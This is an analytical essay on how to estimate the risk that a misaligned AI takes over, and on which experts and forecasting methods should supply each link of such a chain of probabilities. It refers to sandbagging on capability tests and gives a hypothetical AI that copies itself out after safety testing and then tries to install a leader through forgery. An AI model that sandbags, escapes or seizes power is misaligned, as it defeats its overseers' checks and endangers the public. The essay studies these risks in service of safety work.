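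Defining an AI by a benchmark works less well for a misaligned AI that acts on its own. An AI at the top level, which solves every puzzle, could be slightly better than a good human team or far beyond any human. AI systems are approaching that level quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that this would make every risk estimate based on the score too low. A misaligned AI might have a strong reason to sandbag, so the score could be least reliable for the kind of AI the specialists are told to assume.

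Cybench can help show whether an AI could break into a network, but even an accurate score doesn't show whether it would try to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. It also says that observing a system in a laboratory is unlikely to show for certain how it will behave elsewhere.

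### A separate estimate for each level

A political scientist could use the same format to estimate the chance of takeover at each of five levels of AI capability. AI researchers would supply the weight for each level, and could update the weights as AI improves, without consulting the political scientist again. The biosecurity forecasters did something similar when they estimated the risk of an epidemic for several possible results of a laboratory trial.

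For this to work, the levels have to capture everything about AI that affects the political scientist's answer, including the AI available to defenders. In SaferAI's models, attackers get better AI but defences do not improve, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. A government facing a takeover attempt might have AI systems as capable as the attacker's. Five levels for each side would make 25 combinations, so an expert estimating ten values for each would have to make 250 estimates. The 50 estimates in the ransomware study took weeks or months of part-time work.

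Some problems are easier to fix. Researchers could show the levels to different experts in different orders to reduce the pressure to raise every estimate. They could also check for careless answers. In the ransomware study, one expert gave the same estimate at all five levels, and another gave a value only a third of the one for attackers without AI.

### Separating the target from the attacker

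Researchers can also split a link so that specialists estimate the parts that don't depend on the attacker. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studies people who might use AI to write worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. It considers separately what the attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and how much damage would result.

An engineer could estimate how long a city would take to restore power if a misaligned AI disabled its control systems. The answer depends on spare parts, repair crews and backup equipment, and hardly at all on who caused the failure, as long as the question says whether the attacker is still interfering.

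A little evidence suggests that experts can spot bad numbers for parts like these. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. But a false figure for how often misaligned AI systems attempt takeovers would be much harder to catch.

Splitting a question into parts also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues note that experts estimating small parts may each imagine a different way for the attack to happen, so the combined estimate may not describe any coherent attack. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the method, thought asking experts directly about the damage would be more informative than multiplying so many factors, partly because the number of attacks might soar if an attack became very profitable.

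The same could be true of an AI, because one that expects to succeed may be more likely to try. Suppose two versions of an AI are equally likely. The weaker has a 10% chance of attempting a takeover and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The stronger has a 50% chance of trying and a 60% chance of succeeding. The average chance of trying is 30% and the average chance of success is 30.5%, which multiply to about 9%. But the correct total is

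0.5 × 10% × 1% + 0.5 × 50% × 60% ≈ 15%

To get this right, a specialist has to estimate the chance of success among the AIs that would actually try, which is about 50% here. That chance depends on the AIs' aims, but splitting the link was supposed to keep those aims out of the specialist's estimate.

### Ranges instead of single figures

SaferAI's experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure when the evidence is weak, but people also have to judge how wide to make it.

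Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. One might expect experts to give wider ranges when their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation averaged 0.38, but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seem to have allowed for disagreement and others hardly at all. Nobody can say whose ranges were the right width without knowing the true values.

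Ranges also grow quickly when multiplied. If three steps have ranges of 10–50%, 5–40% and 1–30%, the low ends multiply to 0.005% and the high ends to 6%, 1,200 times as much. Simulation usually gives a narrower result, because the true values are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from one expert, so that an expert who is pessimistic about several steps is pessimistic about them in the same run.

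A wide range can be good enough for some decisions. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and impact. A government that would act on any risk above 1% could use an estimate of 5–60%, but not one of 0.01–60%.

### Scoring a forecast whose premise may never come true

These changes don't give specialists feedback on the accuracy of their estimates. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. They can score a conditional forecast only if its premise comes true. If someone answers 100 questions whose premises each have a 5% chance, only about five answers will ever be scored.

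The problem is worse for AI takeover. If a takeover would end the scoring, estimates could be scored only if no takeover happened. A specialist who said 10% would get 0.01 and one who said 0% would get a perfect 0, so anyone who cared only about the score would say 0%, whatever they believed.

Premises based on benchmarks often come true within months, so predictions that depend on them could be checked soon if the outcomes were also easy to measure. Murray and colleagues suggest recording predictions before experiments on how much AI helps people, and comparing other predictions with records of real attacks. One of their models predicts a noticeable rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can complete a whole benchmark. But AI and cybercrime are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell what had caused such a rise. All of this feedback would also be about human attackers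 rather than a misaligned AI. Cooke's method, which tests experts on questions with known answers, has a similar limitation because none of those questions can be about an AI takeover.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The method divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

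In the first study, 1,284 people forecast ten things, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York, for a date a few weeks away. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of bonus.

| How people could win the bonus | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Being closest to the truth | −0.53 |
| Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

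The people trying to match the superforecasters did about as well as those trying to match the truth. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, they did slightly worse than the people trying to match the truth but still better than the random-draw group.

However, the superforecasters were competing to be closest to the truth, so anyone trying to match them was aiming at answers tied to real events. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the setup as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. Nobody could tie a panel's estimate of AI takeover to the truth in this way.

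The second study, in August 2020, did have two teams predict each other's answers. Each team had about a dozen forecasters with strong records. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both in general and if the government immediately adopted each of thirteen policies or policy combinations. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020 (their rankings had a correlation of 0.83).

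But the teams' pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The correlation concerned the policies, so the teams could agree about those and still be wrong about total deaths. Still, reciprocal scoring would not have rewarded anyone for rejecting an optimistic view that both teams shared.

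Karger and colleagues' own model shows why. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the other group, with weight π. Their best answer is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the other group) ÷ (α + π)

If α is 1 and π is 3, someone whose own estimate is 20% and who expects the others to say 4% should answer 8%. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so errors tend to cancel out and each forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess at everyone else's. But two panels of coup scholars might all make the same error because they learned from human plotters. The panels would then agree closely and earn their bonuses even though their answer was wrong.

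The method can also discourage people from using knowledge that few others have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to prevent this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. With a panel of five, that chance is 59%. Real panels would probably be small, because few people are experts on both coups and AI. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than exactly what they believed. They put the average difference at about 15%.

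Anyone who used the method for a chain of probabilities would also have to change the wording. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so Karger and colleagues told forecasters to imagine each policy starting immediately with everything else unchanged. That instruction makes sense for measuring a policy's effect, but in a chain, forecasters have to treat the premise as evidence about the rest of the world.

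Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to planning one to five years ahead, could save an enormous number of lives. The method gives specialists a reason to work hard on a question nobody can settle, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

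### Language models as stand-in experts

Murray and colleagues tested whether language models could substitute for scarce experts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, then compared its estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of the nine human experts.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. When Murray and colleagues combined all the values, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

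The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one model generated all five. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve an easier task, even though they had been told to assume that the first AI could solve the easier tasks too.

These tests measure how closely a model imitates human experts, not how accurate it is. Newer models may do better, but most of what they can learn about coups and attacks still comes from the same human history. They could be useful for testing draft questions. If five simulated experts interpret a question in five ways, the organisers should rewrite it before it takes up weeks of a specialist's time.

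### One link, badly and well asked

Suppose researchers ask political scientists: "Assume that a misaligned, highly capable AI exists. How likely is it to seize control of a national government by 2040?" Three of them answer 1%, 10% and 50%. The first is imagining a chatbot with some stolen passwords, the second a very good hacker, and the third a system that already runs most of an army.

The organisers try again, with the details in the table.

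| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Highly capable" | Completes nine in ten computer-based projects that take a skilled team a month, and usually fails at longer ones |
| How it came to exist | Not stated | Passed its developers' safety tests, then copied itself to outside computers |
| Other AI systems | Not stated | The government has equally capable ones that work as intended |
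| What the AI does | Not stated | Tries to install an obedient leader in a named country, using forged messages and paid helpers |
| What the specialist estimates | Probability of takeover | Probability that most army commanders back the new leader within a week, and that ministries and police then obey for a year |

One political scientist now estimates a 10% chance (range 2–30%) that the commanders back the leader and, if they do, a 40% chance (range 15–70%) that the ministries and police obey. Multiplying the best guesses gives a 4% chance that both happen. For an AI that can complete year-long projects, the same political scientist estimates 25% and 50%, which gives 12.5%. AI researchers think the weaker AI is four times as likely as the stronger one. If both AIs are equally likely to make the attempt, the weighted average is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12.5%, or 5.7%.

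This is a much better estimate than any of the first three, because a colleague who disagreed could say whether the mistake was about commanders, ministries or AI. But it is only the chance that an attempt would work, because the organisers told everyone that the AI was trying to install a leader. The risk from this kind of attempt would be about 0.06% if a misaligned AI had a 1% chance of trying it, and about 4.6% if it had an 80% chance.

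Neither the political scientist nor the AI researchers have a good way to choose between those figures. Many unintended aims would give an AI no use for a government, and tests of existing systems may not reveal what a later one wants. The AI might also choose a method that isn't in the question. The organisers could add a line for "any other method", but the political scientist would have to guess what the AI wanted in order to fill it in.

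## Should each link still go to its own discipline?

The political scientist in that example could judge whether army commanders would back a new leader, but not whether the AI would try to install one. A critic could say that the organisers never assigned the link to political scientists, because somebody still had to guess what the AI was like.

### The objection

Researchers consult specialists because specialists have evidence that other people don't. A scholar of coups has no such evidence about a misaligned AI's abilities and aims, or about the AI systems that might be protecting the government. If those things affect the answer more than armies and ministries do, most of the scholar's estimate is a guess based on no more evidence than a layperson has.

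Readers told that political scientists put the chance of takeover at 5% would probably assume that the figure came from the study of politics. A chain of such figures would seem to combine the knowledge of several disciplines, even if the specialists had all based their views of AI on the same few news stories.

Dividing the chain could also make the total less accurate, because specialists who never meet may picture different AIs. Suppose a takeover requires an epidemic and then a coup. To use invented numbers, a weak AI has a 2% chance of causing the epidemic and a 5% chance of then carrying out the coup, while a strong AI has chances of 50% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a takeover chance of 0.1% for the weak AI and 30% for the strong one. If the biologist pictures the weak AI and the political scientist the strong one, the result is 1.2%, which is wrong for both AIs even though each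 specialist was right about the one they had in mind. An AI researcher who guessed at both links would know less about epidemics and coups, but would at least picture the same AI throughout.

Jackson and colleagues report a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance, who came close to making this objection themselves. The experts said that meaningful estimates need the rare people who know both AI and the domain. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. They write that analysts often turn to experts because tests of AI systems don't measure what a risk model needs, but that relying on experts too heavily moves the uncertainty into the experts' personal judgment without reducing it.

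The workshop was mainly about people misusing AI, and the objection should be stronger for a misaligned AI acting on its own. Cybersecurity analysts have frameworks built for human attackers, but Jackson and colleagues know of no comparable framework for loss of control. They expect a practical understanding of AI to spread, which would make people with both kinds of knowledge less rare. A virologist who works with AI agents every day may well give better answers than one who has only read about them, although experience with mostly obedient agents could be a poor guide to how a misaligned one would behave.

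### How much specialists would still add

Specialists still know the targets of an attack and the people who would respond to it, and we can estimate how much that knowledge helps. Suppose an AI researcher thinks a particular AI's chance of winning over an army, if it tried, could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and a political scientist narrows this to 40–60%. Suppose also that nobody can say whether the chance that the AI would try is 1% or 80%. Before the political scientist's help, the chance of a successful attempt runs from 0.1% to 72%, a factor of 720. Afterwards it runs from 0.4% to 48%, a factor of 120. The range is six times narrower, which is a real improvement, but nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the AI would try.

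This reply justifies asking specialists about armies, power grids and epidemics, but not leaving the whole link for them to estimate. Their answers need checking even on their own subjects. The virologists, for example, overestimated untrained people's laboratory skills.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tried matching experts to subjects on a large scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The 272 participants rated only the risks they were familiar with. For each, they estimated the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. The average estimate for AI misalignment was about 17% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and 9% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the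 risk.

Those two scenarios describe what people would do about AI, but not how capable AI would become or what goals it would have. Each expert had to forecast that themselves, so the 17% is an overall estimate rather than an estimate of what would happen given a particular kind of AI. Even the description of people's efforts was deliberately brief, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power than about risks such as cybercrime, which have a historical record.

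One result gives some support to matching each link to its own discipline. All participants could name the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they knew much about them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks by worry, but twentieth when people who knew the subject rated how severe it would be. The researchers suggest that people may give too much weight to prominent risks outside their own field, though worry and severity are different measures. Matching also has a drawback, since people may specialise in a risk because it already worries them. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the fact that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting.

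### Would anyone else judge better?

A defender of the proposal can also argue that every other judge lacks precedents too, because nobody has seen a misaligned AI attempt a takeover. The main alternatives are AI researchers and superforecasters, and we can now compare some of their forecasts.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Most of the questions that matter for human survival have dates far in the future, but the tournament also included short-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI actually achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY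 are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts did worse on the climate questions, so their advantage on AI is weak evidence that they understand their subjects better. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the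 air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so it makes sense to ask several people about each link, whichever group they come from.

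A smaller comparison also favours people who know AI when the task is forecasting its progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and still did so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved.

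These results are a good reason to have people who follow AI closely estimate the early links, but they are much weaker evidence about who should estimate takeover. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so we can't identify the right long-term estimate by finding the best short-term forecasters.

Different expectations of AI progress don't fully explain the disagreement about long-term risk either. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. When told to assume that AI as capable as people, or AI that transformed the economy, would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate to about 1%, still well below the AI experts' estimate without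 that assumption.

Language models could also make these estimates. However, Murray and colleagues found weaknesses in their simulated experts, and Jackson and colleagues think it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. More capable models might recognise a risk assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers might also distrust a model's estimate even if it were accurate.

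The lack of precedents is therefore a good reason not to give the later links entirely to AI researchers or superforecasters, but it gives us little reason to trust specialists' answers. If no group has evidence about how an AI would behave, we should have less confidence in the whole chain, whoever estimates it.

### Ranking dangers and ruling them out

An unreliable estimate might still show which danger is larger. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards as most effective at preventing it. A government that can afford only one safeguard needs to know only which is best.

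Ranking the routes to takeover works if a mistake about the AI changes every estimate by roughly the same factor. Suppose specialists put an AI's chance of taking over at 3% by cyberattack, 2% by blackmail and 0.1% by epidemic. If the AI is stronger than they assumed and each figure should be ten times higher, the order stays the same. But if the AI has also learned to run laboratories without human help, the epidemic might move from last to first. Specialists therefore need a description of the AI for a ranking too, although a rougher one may be enough.

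The order can also depend on the outcome being forecast. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. For extinction, they put the risk from AI about ten times higher than the risk from nuclear weapons. The two rankings are consistent, because a nuclear war could kill a billion people and leave billions alive. But someone told only that "forecasters rank AI above nuclear war" could easily spend money on the wrong problem.

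Past deaths would be an even worse basis for a ranking. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend. Any trend would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, and it would describe today's AI instead of the future systems people worry about.

Specialists are more useful for ruling out routes to disaster, provided their reasons don't depend on the AI's ability. RAND's conclusion that nuclear weapons couldn't kill everyone is a good example. But ruling out one route may lower the total risk very little if the AI can choose another. Participants in the workshop warned that models covering only a few scenarios may give just a lower bound on the risk. That can still help a government choose between safeguards, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

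### Should anyone's number guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is reliable enough to inform policy, so a better choice of judge would not satisfy them. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a trusted model, or by asking sceptics to accept the forecaster's judgment. The first two are available for asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. There are no suitable past cases or comparable model for AI, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on judgment alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

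They note how much those estimates vary. In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. They also argue on political grounds that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for example, it would owe the people who lost out a better explanation than that experts had guessed 5%.

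A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the first one ahead. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

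Breaking the catastrophe into links partly answers this. Six links with a 10% chance each multiply to one in a million, but each specialist only has to judge a 10% chance. A few hundred questions with known answers would be enough to identify a forecaster who says 15% when the truth is 10%, an error that would raise the total by a factor of about 11 if it were made on all six links. But, as with Cooke's test questions, none of the known answers would be about an AI takeover, so the other half of their argument still stands.

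One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. They argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. Many people would accept that principle for ordinary technologies but reject it for one that might kill them, and better forecasting wouldn't settle whether they are right to make that exception.

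In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defends numbers on different grounds, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because other people can check who has been right about AI progress. The article adds that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about progress, and support forecasts of what AI will be able to do and of its economic effects. The main dispute is about forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in time.

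Their essay is less convincing about whom to trust. They say that if we must use these estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that domain experts forecast less well. The tournament's later accuracy check found no meaningful difference between the two groups overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. The essay also suggests that forecasters overestimate the risk because people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting. That may be true, but on the AI questions answered by 2025, both groups erred in the opposite direction by expecting too little progress.

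Their main criticism still applies to a chain divided among disciplines. The reasoning would at least be visible at each link, as they ask of forecasters, and a government could explain a rule about power grids by citing engineers' evidence. It would find it much harder to defend a rule that depended on the product of all the links, since that includes somebody's guess about the AI's goals. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and engineers and epidemiologists can help identify them without estimating the total risk.

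### Other ways to share the work

If handing over whole links doesn't work, AI specialists could write the premise and domain specialists could base their estimates on it. Everybody, including the biologist and the political scientist, would then picture the same AI.

Whoever wrote the premise would have great influence over the result, because the answer would depend largely on whether they described a weak AI or a strong one. Organisers could limit this influence by having several teams each write a premise, but every extra premise would mean more work for every specialist.

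They would also have to choose the right AI specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Someone who builds excellent image-recognition systems may have no informed view of how an AI might hide its aims. But choosing only people who work on safety would select for concern, since people often take up the subject because they are worried. And neither group can yet say what a future misaligned AI would want, so part of the premise would still be a guess.

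Another option is to put both kinds of specialist on the same panel. The tournament tried something similar with superforecasters and experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated and forecast again in a merged group. After months of forecasting and discussion, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

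Mixed panels evidently don't guarantee agreement. But the members of those groups were mostly trying to persuade one another about the same overall question. An AI researcher and a scholar of coups would have more to exchange, because each knows things the other needs to know. The scholar could ask whether the AI could imitate a general's voice, and the researcher could ask whether a forged order would be enough to move a regiment. They might still disagree about the final probability, but it would be easier to see whether the disagreement was about politics or AI.

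Such panels are expensive, and the organisers would have to find enough people for every link. The scholar might also defer to the AI researcher, so that the panel's answer was only one person's. This would be easier to detect if everyone wrote down an estimate before the discussion.

The most cautious approach would be to ask specialists how much they know instead of asking for a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the probability of a star as 1/3, but only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them is due to ignorance.

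An expert can do the same by dividing 100% among the evidence that something will happen (C), the evidence that it won't (N) and ignorance (I):

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% gives the event a probability of 25%, and so does one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The first has strong evidence that the event probably won't happen, while the second knows almost nothing. Someone who asked only for a probability would think they agreed. Plausibility distinguishes them, because it is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

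This approach also has drawbacks. For the links that depend most on an AI's aims, Plausibility might be close to 100%, which would give a government almost no information. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly when experts conflict, so analysts can't simply multiply them along a chain. The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. If two independent experts find 15% and 20% support for a catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to evidence against it, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn also acknowledges that people have less practice giving these numbers than giving probabilities.

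The ignorance figure could still help organisers decide who should get each question. An engineer might put ignorance at 10% when asked how long a city would take to restore its power, while a scholar of coups might put it at 95% when asked whether an AI would attempt one. The organisers would then know that they had sent the second question to the wrong discipline. If AI researchers also put their ignorance at 95%, no discipline would be the right one to ask yet.
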